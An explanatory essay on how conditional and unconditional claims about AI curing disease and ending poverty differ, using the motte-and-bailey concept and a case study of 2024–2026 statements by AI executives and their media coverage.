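# Conditional and Unconditional Claims About AI's Benefits in Public Argument

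## Conditional and unconditional claims, and how speakers move between them

Much of the public case for artificial intelligence (AI) rests on benefits that have not arrived yet, such as an end to disease and poverty. Speakers make an unconditional claim when they say a benefit will come, as in "AI will cure disease." They make a conditional claim when they say it will come if something else holds, as in "If AI is built safely, it will cure disease." The condition may be safe systems (roughly, systems that do what their developers and users intend without causing large-scale harm), completed clinical trials, or a fair distribution of the gains.

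The same person may make both kinds of claim, sometimes in one interview. Critics accuse some advocates of promoting the unconditional claim but defending only the conditional one. Whether that accusation is fair depends partly on what the two claims mean and partly on how a speaker moves from one to the other.

### What each sentence commits its speaker to

*Hedged Assertion* (Benton and van Elswyk, 2020) describes assertion as an act by which speakers commit themselves to a proposition. Someone who says "AI will cure disease" makes that commitment regardless of how work on AI safety turns out. If developers build dangerous systems and the diseases remain, the speaker was wrong and cannot cite the danger as an excuse.

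Philosophers still disagree about what "if" means. Dorothy Edgington, who surveys the dispute in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001), favours the view that a conditional statement is a commitment made under a supposition. On this view, if the condition turns out true, the speaker is committed just as if she had asserted the rest of the sentence outright. If it turns out false, she has asserted nothing that events could refute, although she did express a belief. *A Theory of Conditional Assertion* (2019) quotes W. V. Quine's starker version, that when the condition fails, the affirmation is "as if it had never been made".

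That is too stark for public argument. The 2019 paper considers a politician who announces, "If Congress passes a health-care bill, I will sign it." Even if Congress never passes one, the announcement may affect which bills its members bring forward. A sentence about safe AI and disease can likewise attract money and goodwill long before anybody knows whether the condition holds. The paper separates the content of a conditional from such side effects. Once hearers learn that the condition has failed, the conditional adds nothing to what they know about the world, but they can still infer what the speaker believed or intended.

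An example with invented numbers shows how much the conditional and unconditional claims differ. Let S stand for "AI is built safely" and B for the benefit, "AI cures disease". Suppose the probability of S is 0.8, the probability of B given S, written P(B|S), is 0.5, and the probability of B without S is 0.1. There are four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Probability | Speaker of "AI will cure disease" | Speaker of "if AI is built safely, it will cure disease" |
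|---|---|---|---|
| Safe AI, cure | 0.40 | right | right |
| Safe AI, no cure | 0.40 | wrong | wrong |
| Unsafe AI, cure | 0.02 | right | untested |
| Unsafe AI, no cure | 0.18 | wrong | untested |

The probability of the unconditional claim is the sum over both ways of getting a cure:

P(B) = P(B|S) × P(S) + P(B|not S) × P(not S)

P(B) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.42

The conditional claim has a probability of 0.5, because only the rows with safe AI count for or against it. If a bet on this claim returns the stake when AI is not safe, the bettor loses 40 per cent of the time and gets her money back 20 per cent of the time, whereas someone who bets on the unconditional claim loses 58 per cent of the time.

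The gap between 0.5 and 0.42 is modest, and a little algebra shows why:

P(B|S) − P(B) = P(not S) × [P(B|S) − P(B|not S)] = 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08

So dropping the condition exaggerates the claim only slightly when safe AI is nearly certain, or when safety has little effect on whether the cures arrive. Much of the disagreement over unconditional claims is about how likely safe AI is or how much the cures depend on safety.

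If the probability of safe AI drops to 0.3 and nothing else changes, P(B) falls to 0.22, while the conditional claim stays at 0.5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that conditional probabilities typically do not move when only the likelihood of the condition changes. This is probably the most important fact about them for public argument. A hearer who knows only that a speaker accepts "if AI is built safely, it will cure disease" cannot tell how likely the speaker thinks safe AI is. An optimist who puts it at 95 per cent and a pessimist who puts it at 5 per cent can both say the sentence sincerely.

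A claim about what AI will do for medicine if it is safe needs evidence about what safe systems could do, even when safety is unlikely. Introductory logic treats "if A, B" as true whenever A is false, and on that reading anyone who expected unsafe AI would have to accept every promise about safe AI, however silly. In Edgington's example, a speaker is 90 per cent sure that Sue will not get a job offer, and thinks it only 10 per cent likely that Sue would decline one. The textbook rule gives "if Sue gets an offer, she will decline it" a probability of 91 per cent, but people do not reason that way.

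### Hedges and conditions

If the probability is 0.5, "will" is too strong even in the conditional sentence. A speaker with these beliefs would also need a hedge, such as "could", "potentially" or "I think", which weakens a claim without naming a condition.

Hedges and conditions have different effects, though people often confuse them because both sound cautious. In *Hedged testimony*, the philosopher Peter van Elswyk imagines someone asking which dog splooted (lay flat with its back legs stretched out). "The corgi splooted" and "I think the corgi splooted" give the same answer, but the speaker offers the second with less force. A condition instead limits the cases the speaker vouches for, without reducing the force of the claim.

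For the speaker whose overall probability of a cure is 0.42, "AI may cure disease" reports the belief honestly. But 0.40 of that 0.42 comes from outcomes in which the AI is safe. A listener who hears only "may" learns that the speaker is unsure, but not that safety work would change the odds. "If AI is built safely, it may cure disease" is a much worse slogan, but she can learn both things from it.

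Speakers can stretch the meaning of a condition, a weakness that hedges lack. If "built safely" comes to mean "built so that everything turns out well", P(B|S) becomes 1 by definition and the claim is no longer informative. Any disappointing outcome would then count as proof that the AI was not built safely. A usable condition is one that people can check without first knowing whether the benefit arrived.

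Stating a condition can also be a way to ask people to act. In *Conditional Optimism*, the economist Paul Romer compares complacent optimism to the feeling of a child waiting for presents, and conditional optimism to that of a child planning a treehouse, who needs wood, nails and some other kids to help. Romer is writing about climate and growth rather than AI. His condition is that policies start modestly, grow, and steer innovation towards beneficial discoveries, and the benefits he attaches to it include an end to extreme poverty. In *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, the blogger Noah Smith similarly distinguishes "passive" (or "unconditional") optimism, the view that technology improves life whatever people do, from "active" (or "conditional") optimism, the view that it does so only if they act. On either account, a speaker who leaves out the condition is no longer asking for help.

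### The motte-and-bailey doctrine

Critics who think that speakers exploit the gap between a bold claim and a careful one usually call the move a "motte-and-bailey". The philosopher Nicholas Shackel coined the term in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (2005) for a habit he saw in postmodernist writing. It comes from a type of medieval castle that had a stone tower on a mound, the motte, surrounded by an area of land, the bailey, with a ditch or similar barrier at its edge. People wanted to live in the bailey because the motte was dark and damp, but attackers could not easily take the motte. The defenders held the ditch against a light attack but withdrew to the tower under a heavy one, waited for the attackers to give up, and then moved back out.

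Shackel uses "bailey" for a position that its holders want but can defend only lightly, and "motte" for a duller position that they can defend well. The defining feature of a motte-and-bailey doctrine is "systematic vacillation" between the two. The simplest case, which he calls a Troll's Truism, is a slightly ambiguous statement that can be read as a trivial truth or an exciting falsehood, where the truth makes the falsehood seem credible. For example, "reality is socially constructed" sounds like a discovery about the world until the speaker explains that she means only that our beliefs about it are socially constructed.

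Shackel's longest example is Michel Foucault, who wrote that truth "is already power" and elsewhere defined "truth" as a system of procedures for producing and circulating statements. Shackel replaces the word with its definition throughout the passage, which leaves a set of fairly ordinary remarks about institutions. One can do much the same with a speech about AI by putting the missing condition back into each sentence and seeing how exciting the speech still is.

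As the term "motte and bailey" spread, people began to call the pattern a fallacy or a kind of equivocation. Shackel objected to both labels in 2014. A fallacy is a bad argument, whereas a motte-and-bailey doctrine is a body of propositions. Equivocation shifts the meaning of a word, and a speaker can move from bailey to motte without doing that. The AI case supports his second objection, since "cure" and "disease" mean the same in both of the sentences at the start of this section, which differ only in whether they include an "if" clause. A speaker can still use such a doctrine to argue fallaciously, most crudely by reasoning "motte, therefore bailey". An advocate does this by listing good reasons to think that safe AI would speed up drug discovery, then concluding that AI will cure disease.

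Most people who use the term "motte and bailey" met it through Scott Alexander's blog post *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014). In his version, someone makes a bold, controversial claim, retreats to an obvious one when challenged, and insists that it was what they meant all along. When the argument is over, they return to the bold claim. In one of his examples, a seller of quack medicine promises to cure cancer, says under questioning that patients need hope and that even a placebo relieves stress, and then goes back to promising cures. The AI advocate's retreat is only partly similar, because it keeps the same enormous benefit and adds a condition, while the quack retreats to a different and much smaller benefit.

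The motte-and-bailey analogy is strained here. A proper motte is dull, but "if AI is built safely, it will cure disease" is a large prediction about medicine that a sceptic can dispute on its own terms. It counts as a motte only by comparison with the unconditional claim, because it is immune to one objection, that the AI might not be safe.

Alexander also describes the opposite abuse, which he calls weak-manning. The critic takes the least defensible claim anyone on the other side has made and treats it as the whole position. A speaker who has always stated the condition can fairly complain of weak-manning when a critic responds as though she had promised a cure outright. Alexander's remedy for both abuses is to argue about one specific proposition at a time instead of debating vague clusters of ideas.

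The concept of a motte and bailey is vaguer than its popularity suggests, although Shackel wrote that diagnosing a philosophical doctrine as one is "invariably fatal" to it. Whether a claim is defensible depends on who is defending it and what they know, so a better-informed colleague may be able to defend a claim that one spokesperson abandons at the first question. Nearly every serious view also has a well-supported core with more speculative ideas around it. A scientist who is sure that AI helps to predict protein structures and hopes that it will transform medicine holds both kinds of claim, and there is nothing dishonest in that. The fault lies in switching between the two, and observers disagree about when they have seen this happen. The pseudonymous blogger Screwtape, in *Mob and Bailey* (2023), doubted that more than 70 per cent of people would agree on any particular real example.

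### Four ways a condition goes missing

The public can end up with an unconditional claim for several reasons, even when a conditional version also exists. These cases look similar at first, but the full motte-and-bailey pattern occurs only when a speaker retreats to the conditional claim after being challenged.

Retreat under challenge has three steps. A speaker says that AI will cure disease. When an interviewer asks about the risks, the speaker replies that of course it all depends on getting safety right. A week later, with no interviewer present, the speaker again says that AI will cure disease. The pattern requires this return to the unconditional claim without new evidence. A speaker who stays with the conditional claim has corrected herself, and one who returns to the unconditional claim with new evidence for it has argued properly.

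Speakers who tailor a claim to their audience change it without being challenged. An executive might tell investors that AI will cure disease, then tell a parliamentary committee that it will do so if companies and regulators manage the dangers. Each audience may hear a consistent message for years. This is in one respect harder to catch than the castle manoeuvre, because people who hear the unconditional claim may never hear the conditional one. It can also be innocent, since speakers often shorten what they say for general audiences and conditions are easy to cut.

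A writer may also state a condition once and never repeat it. For example, an essay might open by saying that everything in it assumes the risks have been handled, then describe cured diseases for thirty pages in the plain future tense. The opening assumption still logically applies to every later sentence, so the writer has not contradicted anything. But a reader who starts at page twenty, or who has forgotten page one, will read the later claims as unconditional.

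Finally, someone else may remove the condition. A reporter quotes only the second half of a sentence, or an enthusiast repeats only the exciting part, and the speaker appears to have made a promise she never made. Screwtape illustrates the effect with a dialogue in which Bob seems to alternate between mildly defending tautologies and abusing anyone who dislikes them. Screwtape then reprints the dialogue with two of Bob's five lines, the abusive ones, attributed to Bella, which shows that each speaker had been consistent throughout. Another blog post, *Motte/bailey doctrine is often a byproduct of distributed argumentation*, makes the general point that what looks like one person's strategy can be the sum of many people arguing separately.

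This makes accusations against groups hard to settle. *Against accusing people of motte and bailey* describes a hypothetical movement in which some members always make a sensible claim, some always make a wild one, and some make the wild claim until challenged and then fall back on the sensible one. A critic can always find members who switch. If an honest member who has only made the sensible claim produces years of careful statements, the critic will dismiss them all as the "motte". The essay allows that some groups may do this deliberately. Its example is the youth wings of Finnish political parties, which often make more radical claims than their parent parties, probably in part by design and in part because young people are more radical. Outsiders cannot tell how much is by design, so the party can always deny it.

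Members of a philosophical school accept a shared body of ideas, so critics can reasonably hold them to it collectively, even when some members make the bold claims and others the cautious ones. The people who talk about AI and disease, including company heads, investors, medical researchers and headline writers, have no shared doctrine. To accuse any one of them of motte and bailey, a critic therefore needs dated quotations from that person showing the bold claim, then the retreat, then the return to the bold claim. Even then, a fair critic would want to know whether the speaker would be content for everyone to settle on the conditional claim.

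## What AI leaders have said about ending disease and poverty

By the summer of 2026, the promise that AI would cure cancer had become common. Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, called it "a nearly universal feature" of chief executives' messaging, and members of the US cabinet were making it too. Some speakers attach a condition to the promise, others only hedge it, and occasionally a speaker does neither.

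### Company heads and cabinet members

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made his version of the promise in a blog post. *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?* (Demsas, 2026) lists several more, by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and two US cabinet members, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum and Energy Secretary Chris Wright. TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026) paraphrases predictions that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made in early November 2026.

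| Speaker and occasion | Wording | Condition beside it | Hedge | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, blog post, September 2025 | "Maybe with 10GW of compute, AI can figure out how to cure cancer" | "If AI stays on the trajectory that we think it will" | "Maybe" | Transformer |
| Hassabis, *60 Minutes*, 2025 | "cure all disease" | None in the fragment | "Can", in Demsas's paraphrase | Demsas |
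| Burgum, in *The Hill*, by June 2026 | "curing cancer", one of the "wonderful things that can come from AI" | None in the fragment | "Can" | Demsas |
| Burgum, in Gizmodo, by June 2026 | "not only gonna cure cancer, but it's gonna eliminate all kinds of drudgery" | None in the fragment | None | Demsas |
| Wright, in *Fortune*, by June 2026 | turning "most cancers" into "manageable conditions" | None in the fragment | "Could help", in Demsas's paraphrase | Demsas |
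| Brockman, early November 2026 | Significant strides in treating disease within 12 to 18 months; eventually, death as a choice (paraphrase) | None reported | "Could", for death only | TechSpot |

Altman hedged his claim and made it conditional on how capable AI becomes. He wrote that AI might "figure out how" to cure cancer with perhaps 10 gigawatts (GW) of computing power, roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors. His condition doesn't address whether the systems are safe or who would get the treatment. Even if AI did work out a cure, somebody would still have to test it and make it. According to Transformer, AI data centres already draw an estimated 30GW worldwide, but Altman was presumably imagining 10GW devoted to one problem.

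The Hassabis entry needs more caution because it quotes only three of his words, without their context, and the "can" is Demsas's. Ramesh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO predicts AI could help cure major diseases within 10 years*, gives a fuller account of what Hassabis said on another occasion, a fireside chat at the Indian Institute of Science. He said there that a new drug typically takes about ten years to develop and that AI could potentially cut this to months or even weeks. As evidence he cited AlphaFold, DeepMind's system that has predicted more than 200 million protein structures. According to Ramesh, he also acknowledged that once a structure is known, researchers still have to establish that a compound works, has suitable properties and does no serious harm. Hassabis himself therefore attached a condition of the "completed trials" kind.

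Burgum's remark in Gizmodo is the plainest of the six, a future-tense claim with no hedge or condition. Wright's is more modest, since he talks about living with cancer instead of curing it.

Brockman has also given an example of a benefit that he says AI has already brought. According to Demsas, he posted about a man who treated his dog's cancer with a personalised vaccine developed with help from ChatGPT. She writes that the treatment extended the dog's life, and that ChatGPT helped the owner find the right people, machines and techniques but neither made the drug nor cured the dog.

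These speakers do not all mean the same thing by "AI" or "cure". Demsas explains that when Hassabis talks about curing cancer, he means using tools that speed up protein prediction and drug discovery. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is relying on recursive self-improvement, in which a model trains a better model until one is capable enough to solve almost anything. Recursive self-improvement carries much greater risks, so a condition about safety matters more to Amodei's claim than to Hassabis's. Epidemiologists sometimes count a cancer as cured when patients who have survived for five years are statistically indistinguishable from everyone else. Better screening could achieve much of that without any new drug. Five-year survival is close to 100 per cent for breast cancer that doctors catch while it is localised, but about a third once it has spread.

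Some conditions take the form of requests to governments. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, published a manifesto that asked the US government to help society develop cures faster by "streamlining" how regulators test and approve treatments. Amodei had made a similar argument in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. "If my predictions about AI are correct," he wrote, many highly effective treatments would soon start to appear, and regulators should be ready to take them seriously. Transformer quotes both men, as well as Eric Kelsic, who runs the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. Kelsic separated the bold claim from the careful one by answering his own questions, saying "No" to whether AI will cure cancer and "Absolutely yes" to whether it will be a critical part of how people cure all disease.

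### Poverty and growth

Anthropic's wording on poverty is vaguer than its wording on disease. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) looked back on an earlier essay and listed "economic development" among the fields in which AI could contribute to "enormous advances" in a world that used it "to raise the quality of life for everyone". On the website for its share sale, Anthropic tells investors that AI, "if managed well", could "greatly increase economic growth rates".

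Neither statement is quite a promise to end poverty. An economy can grow quickly while its poorest people gain very little, so a claim about poverty needs a condition about sharing the gains as well as one about safety. Amodei includes sharing in his description of the good outcome with the words "for everyone". The sentence about growth says only "managed well", which may or may not include sharing.

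Anthropic has acknowledged elsewhere that the gains might not be shared. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a warning from the company's share prospectus that AI could "concentrate power and wealth both within and between countries". The economy could then grow as predicted without making poor people better off. Burgum's promise to "eliminate all kinds of drudgery, repetitive jobs" has a similar gap, because the people who now do those jobs would need another source of income.

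### Dario Amodei, from essay to investor video

Amodei has made both careful and bold public claims over two years, and enough of his wording is on record to follow them step by step.

In October 2024 Dario Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay about how good a future with powerful AI could be. By "powerful AI" he meant, roughly, systems that outdo leading human experts in most fields. Near the top he wrote that he would sketch such a world "if everything goes right" and warned that the contents were bound to be guesses. He explained that the rest would sound bolder because he thought a concrete picture would do more for the discussion than a heavily hedged one.

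Amodei's medical aims in his 2024 essay were narrower than the ones he later presented to investors. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) compares the two. In the essay, he described eliminating most cancers, though he said rare or difficult ones might persist. He emphasised preventing Alzheimer's disease, since existing damage could be hard to undo. He also discussed better treatments for heart disease and hoped to cure or prevent most mental illnesses.

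The essay's timetable also depended on when powerful AI arrived. Amodei expected AI to compress 50 to 100 years of biomedical progress into the five to ten years after that.

In a January 2026 essay about AI's risks, Amodei restated the main condition. He wrote that his 2024 essay had described a civilisation "where the risks had been addressed" and where people used powerful AI "with skill and compassion".

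On 15 August 2026, Dario Amodei wrote on X that saying AI will cure cancer had become "more a cliché than it is inspiring" and that most people thought it deceptive. Constantin (2026) reported the posts the next day in *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*. Amodei wrote that the fairest criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they "haven't yet delivered" on their big promises, and he thought "actually curing cancer" would win people over. He complained that people no longer believed the prediction, but he did not call it false or say that it needed an "if".

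Anthropic was by then preparing its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. On 26 October it published the prospectus, the legal document that describes a company to potential shareholders. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) puts the length at roughly 300 pages, with about 90 on risk (Nolan counts 94). Those pages cover every kind of threat to the business, including a dispute with the Pentagon and damage to Amodei's reputation, and only a much shorter passage concerns the end of humanity. In it, Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if companies built and ran it without "appropriate safeguards, oversight, and security measures".

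That sentence opens with the words "Concerns have been raised". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, objected in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that existential risk comes up "briefly only in the passive voice" and that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot".

The prospectus's introduction also says, according to ABC News, that "if managed well", AI could speed up science, raise growth and "bring cures for major diseases within reach". Both this sentence and the one about catastrophe say "could", and both make the outcome depend on nearly the same thing, how well AI is managed.

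Unusually for someone who makes conditional claims, Amodei has given a figure for one way the condition could fail. Nolan reports that he puts the probability of AI destroying humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. Suppose that such a catastrophe would come before the cures. Then even if he were certain that AI would end these diseases in every other case, his overall probability of a cure could be no higher than 75 to 90 per cent. (If the catastrophe came after the cures, this ceiling would not apply.)

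In a letter to investors first published with the prospectus, Anthropic's seven founders wrote that AI "will profoundly accelerate" progress in biology and medicine, "potentially curing" cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease, rare genetic diseases and the major infectious diseases (quoted in Constantin 2026, *Can AI cure cancer?*). They presented the acceleration as certain and the cures as only possible, and did not say in that sentence what the cures depend on. They also gave a present-day example, which needs no condition: Anthropic's work can cut the writing of clinical trial reports "from months to minutes".

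On 10 November, Anthropic (2026) announced the start of its roadshow, a series of presentations to investors before a share sale. The shares on offer were expected to sell for a total of about $58 billion to $64 billion. In a 42-minute video accompanying the roadshow, Amodei names cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness, and says "these will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade".

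He hedges the date in that sentence, and he seems less unsure that somebody will do the job than how long it will take. He also leaves out the exceptions he made in 2024. For his new timetable to fit the essay's, powerful AI must already exist if medicine needs ten years of it to reach that goal, or must arrive within the next five years if medicine needs only five.

Amodei does state a condition nearby, saying that "if we do this right, we can create an age of miracles". He does not specify what "this" refers to, or whether "we" means Anthropic or everybody. The order of the prediction and this remark also matters, and the published accounts do not settle it. Constantin and TechSpot both print the prediction first and write that Amodei "added" the line about miracles. But the blogger Manton Reece copied out part of the clip on the day it appeared, and in his version the prediction is followed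 immediately by a different remark, that "the company that gets the risks right" will also be the one society trusts (Reece, 2026, *Disease relics*).

If Reece's transcript is continuous, "if we do this right" cannot have come directly after the prediction. It may well have come before, in which case the "if" plausibly covers the four diseases, since they sound like examples of what happens when people do it right. If the press order is correct, the "if" applies to the age of miracles and the medical prediction is unconditional. Journalists sometimes rearrange quotations and bloggers sometimes trim them, so either version could be altered. Reece seems to have edited at least slightly, because his text lacks a few small words that both outlets print.

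Constantin takes Amodei's remark about trust as tying the promise to safety, but the connection is loose. Amodei says that a company that handles the risks well will get society's permission to build the benefits. That gives a company a reason to be careful, but he doesn't say in that remark that the cures depend on care.

People who watched the video on Anthropic's site were more likely to see the condition, because Anthropic placed the sentence containing "if managed well" above the video.

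### How the prediction travelled

Most people saw the claim elsewhere. On the evening of 10 November, an X user called NIK posted that, according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, all four kinds of illness "will be cured in less than 10 years", followed by "ACCELERATE", a slogan of people who want faster AI development. The post had 2.45 million views when Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of AI companies, reproduced it two days later. In *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*, Marcus (2026) called Amodei's claims an overpromise and collected other people's replies.

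In one line, NIK changed "relics of the past" to "cured" and dropped "I think" and "if we do this right". The line's last word turned a prediction that Amodei had surrounded with discussion of risk into an argument for going faster.

Other accounts altered the claim in other ways.

| Account | Wording of the headline or post | "If we do this right" |
|---|---|---|
| NIK's post, in Marcus | "will be cured in less than 10 years" | Absent |
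| Post by the journalist Meg Tirrell, in Marcus | Amodei's own sentence, with "I think" | Absent |
| Ramesh | "could help cure major diseases within 10 years" | Absent |
| EconoTimes | "could make four diseases less intractable" | Absent, though the article explains the 2024 essay's condition |
| TechSpot | "promise AI will eliminate cancer and Alzheimer's within a decade" | Quoted in the article |
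| Constantin | "claim AI will end cancer within a decade" | Quoted in the article |

None of the headlines or posts includes the condition. Two of the headlines add a "could" that Amodei never used in his prediction, which makes him sound more modest than he was. Ramesh gives the prediction in full further down, but she leaves out the condition and reports the line about miracles only as a "possibility", a hedge Amodei did not make.

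Many of the critics Marcus collected were responding to NIK's caption. Eric Topol, a cardiologist who describes himself as very optimistic about AI in health, quoted it when he called the goal impossible. The virologist Angela Rasmussen also quoted it, and joked about testing for every disease with one drop of blood, an allusion to the fraudulent company Theranos. Her joke had 265,000 views. Dave Ricks, who runs the drug company Eli Lilly, was instead replying to Tirrell's accurate quotation when he said that the outcome would be amazing but was "not likely". The journalist John Cassidy posted a shorter version of the claim, "AI will cure mental illness within a decade", without saying who had made it.

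The missing condition, "if we do this right," probably did not cause much of this hostility. Most of the critics' objections were about the length of clinical trials and the shortage of biological data, and including the condition would not have addressed either one.

### Challenges and replies

None of the cases above shows the full motte-and-bailey pattern of bold claim, retreat and return.

The nearest example is what Amodei said between August and November 2026. He conceded in August that talk of curing cancer had gone stale, and less than three months later he told investors that cancer would be a relic within a decade. But he did not make the claim conditional in his August posts. He said instead that the companies had not delivered, which is arguably a more damaging admission. He also had some new work to point to by November. Anthropic had said on 27 October that it had research partnerships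 with six organisations developing medicines, as well as its own drug programmes, although Ramesh notes that most of this work had not reached human trials.

The same posts describe how Amodei answered critics who had accused him of frightening the public. According to Constantin, he said his messaging had not been "disproportionately negative" and pointed to *Machines of Loving Grace*, which describes AI's benefits. This is the reverse of a motte-and-bailey, in which critics would have accused him of overpromising and he would have cited the risks.

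In November, Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, complained of overpromising, saying that curing cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years was impossible. Constantin contrasted Lauterbach's objection with the founders' letter, but the letter was already more than two weeks old, so it could not have been a reply to him.

The other three ways of losing a condition are easier to find. Someone else removed the condition in NIK's post and, to a lesser degree, in the headlines. *Machines of Loving Grace* is nearly a pure example of a text that states its condition once, at the start of a long discussion. Altman's blog post does this on a smaller scale, since his "if" is in the sentence before the one about cancer, and anyone who quotes only the second sentence loses it. The investor video may be another example, if the condition came first.

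It is harder to tell whether speakers tailored their claims to their audiences. Anthropic used careful wording in the prospectus and its boldest wording in the video, but both were for investors, so the difference may have more to do with the medium. Lawyers go over every line of a prospectus, while a man talking to a camera is more likely to say "will". Burgum's two remarks also differ in strength, though neither includes a condition.

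That last point also applies to Brockman's predictions, at least as reported. Some of the boldest statements on record are unconditional, and the people who made them have not also given a careful version.

True retreats therefore look rare, but the evidence is limited. Amodei and Altman made most of their claims in essays, posts, a legal filing and a promotional video, where nobody could interrupt to ask about the risks. Retreats are more likely in live interviews and hearings, which supplied few of the statements here.

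## The charge that dropping the condition misleads the public

Critics say that someone who claims "AI will cure cancer" may mislead the public about the choices it faces, even if the speaker never retreats from the claim. They argue that the unconditional promise makes caution look like a way of killing people, reaches far more people than the warnings do, and could never be refuted. Some of these complaints are much better supported than others.

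### From lives lost to speed

*Why Superintelligence Won’t Cure Cancer* (2026) is a podcast episode from the Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit that criticises the technology industry. The host, Tristan Harris, describes an argument he hears from "accelerationists", people who want AI development to go faster. The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, will cure cancer.
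2. Cancer kills almost 10 million people a year.
3. Slowing the work on superintelligence postpones the cure, so people die whom faster work would have saved.
4. Anyone who slows it, even because of serious risks, is therefore letting people die, and the biggest risk is going too slowly.

Harris calls the people in step 3 the "invisible graveyard". By his figure, each day of delay would add about 27,000 people to it, so hardly any safety measure looks worth the delay.

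He thinks the promise works on politicians. He recalls that at Senator Chuck Schumer's AI Insight Forum, which brought the heads of the big technology companies to the Senate, people with cancer in the family (including, he thinks, Senator Mike Rounds) would make "puppy dog eyes" and plead that AI could cure it. This is one critic's memory of one event, and in his account they said only that AI "could" cure cancer.

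The company heads heard at the start of the episode are careful too. Amodei says that AI "will help us cure cancer", Altman talks about tools that "one day can help", and Hassabis says "maybe". Harris then tells listeners that the promise is "Not help with cancer, not improve treatment, but cure cancer." Harris, a critic, removed the hedges and so made step 1 stronger than any of the three speakers had. The Center for Humane Technology also plays no clip of anyone asserting steps 3 and 4.

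Still, an unconditional promise naturally leads to this argument, which fails once the condition is restored. Suppose step 1 reads "if superintelligence is built safely, it will cure cancer." A delay then postpones the cure in cases where the AI would have been safe anyway, but it may also make the AI safe in some cases where it would have been unsafe. Slowing the work could therefore lead to more deaths or fewer, depending on which effect is larger.

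Recall the invented numbers, in which the probability of safe AI, P(S), was 0.8, and the probability of a cure was 0.5 with safe AI and 0.1 without it. The overall probability of a cure, P(B), was 0.42. If haste cuts P(S) to 0.6, then

P(B) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.34

Haste has made the cure less likely, although "if AI is built safely, it will cure cancer" is exactly as probable as before.

The example assumes that haste changes only the chance of safe AI, not what safe AI could do for medicine. It treats unsafe AI as no worse than a missed cure, though some unsafe outcomes would kill more people than cancer does. It also counts a cure in 2035 the same as a cure in 2045, though at Harris's figure up to 100 million people would die in between.

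Including that loss makes the argument fairer. Even without AI, the deaths would not go on for ever. Amodei wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 per cent a year, and that human science is already on track to eliminate most cancer this century. If human researchers would beat cancer unaided 50 years after hurried AI might, hurried AI offers a 0.34 chance of 50 extra years without cancer deaths, an expected 17 years. Careful AI that arrives T years later offers an expected 0.42 × (50 − T) years. That is 18.9 years with a five-year delay, which is better than hurrying, and 14.7 years with a fifteen-year delay, which is worse. The break-even delay depends heavily on how much hurrying would reduce safety.

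| P(S) with haste (0.8 without) | P(B) with haste | Longest delay worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.34 | about 9.5 years |
| 0.70 | 0.38 | about 4.8 years |
| 0.75 | 0.40 | about 2.4 years |
| 0.80 | 0.42 | none |

The bottom row is the accelerationists' argument, and it is sound if delay does not improve safety at all. Some advocates believe something close to that, because they deny that the benefits depend on solving safety. Everyone else needs an estimate of how much a year of delay would improve safety, and Harris and his guest do not give one.

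Anthropic's prospectus gives some support to the idea that haste is risky. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, quotes its warning that model capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" the matching safety measures. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely this is. It is still some evidence, because Anthropic has good reason to want investors to think otherwise.

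Harris's guest, the physician Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, disputes step 3 instead. She calls the choice between cures with extinction risk and no cures a "false choice", because slowing superintelligence need not slow medical AI. The systems that read mammograms or predict whether a compound is toxic are specialised models, which small companies and universities train on carefully prepared data. In her view, the race to superintelligence may delay cures by drawing money away. She puts spending on that race at more than $540 billion in 2026, about 75 times the US National Cancer Institute's $7.2 billion a year.

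The ratio is weaker evidence than it sounds, since investors who gave up on superintelligence would not necessarily fund cancer research instead. Javorsky also says that specialised tools carry none of the systemic risks, which is a stronger claim than she needs. Her reply works if the tools are much safer and can deliver a good share of the cures. It does expose an ambiguity in the slogan "AI will cure cancer". Specialised tools that already work make the slogan credible, and that credibility carries over to a general system that doesn't exist yet.

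### Who hears the hopes and who hears the warnings

When Amodei's essay on AI's benefits came out in October 2024, some readers who worried about extinction objected that Anthropic had published nothing comparable on how AI might kill everyone. The essay gave a long, vivid and accessible account of cured diseases. In its public writing about the dangers, the company preferred the word "catastrophic", which most people would also apply to far smaller disasters. On this view, the essay misled by selection, even if each sentence in it was sincere.

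The essay partly answers the objection. Amodei opens by saying that he thinks and talks "a lot" about the risks. He explains that Anthropic had said little about the benefits, partly because AI companies that praise their own technology "can come off like propagandists", and that it would probably keep talking mostly about risks. He had already made his concerns public by signing a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that named extinction as a risk from AI and, that July, by giving the US Senate written testimony on the dangers. But few members of the public read Senate testimony, and the objection was about what ordinary readers would come across.

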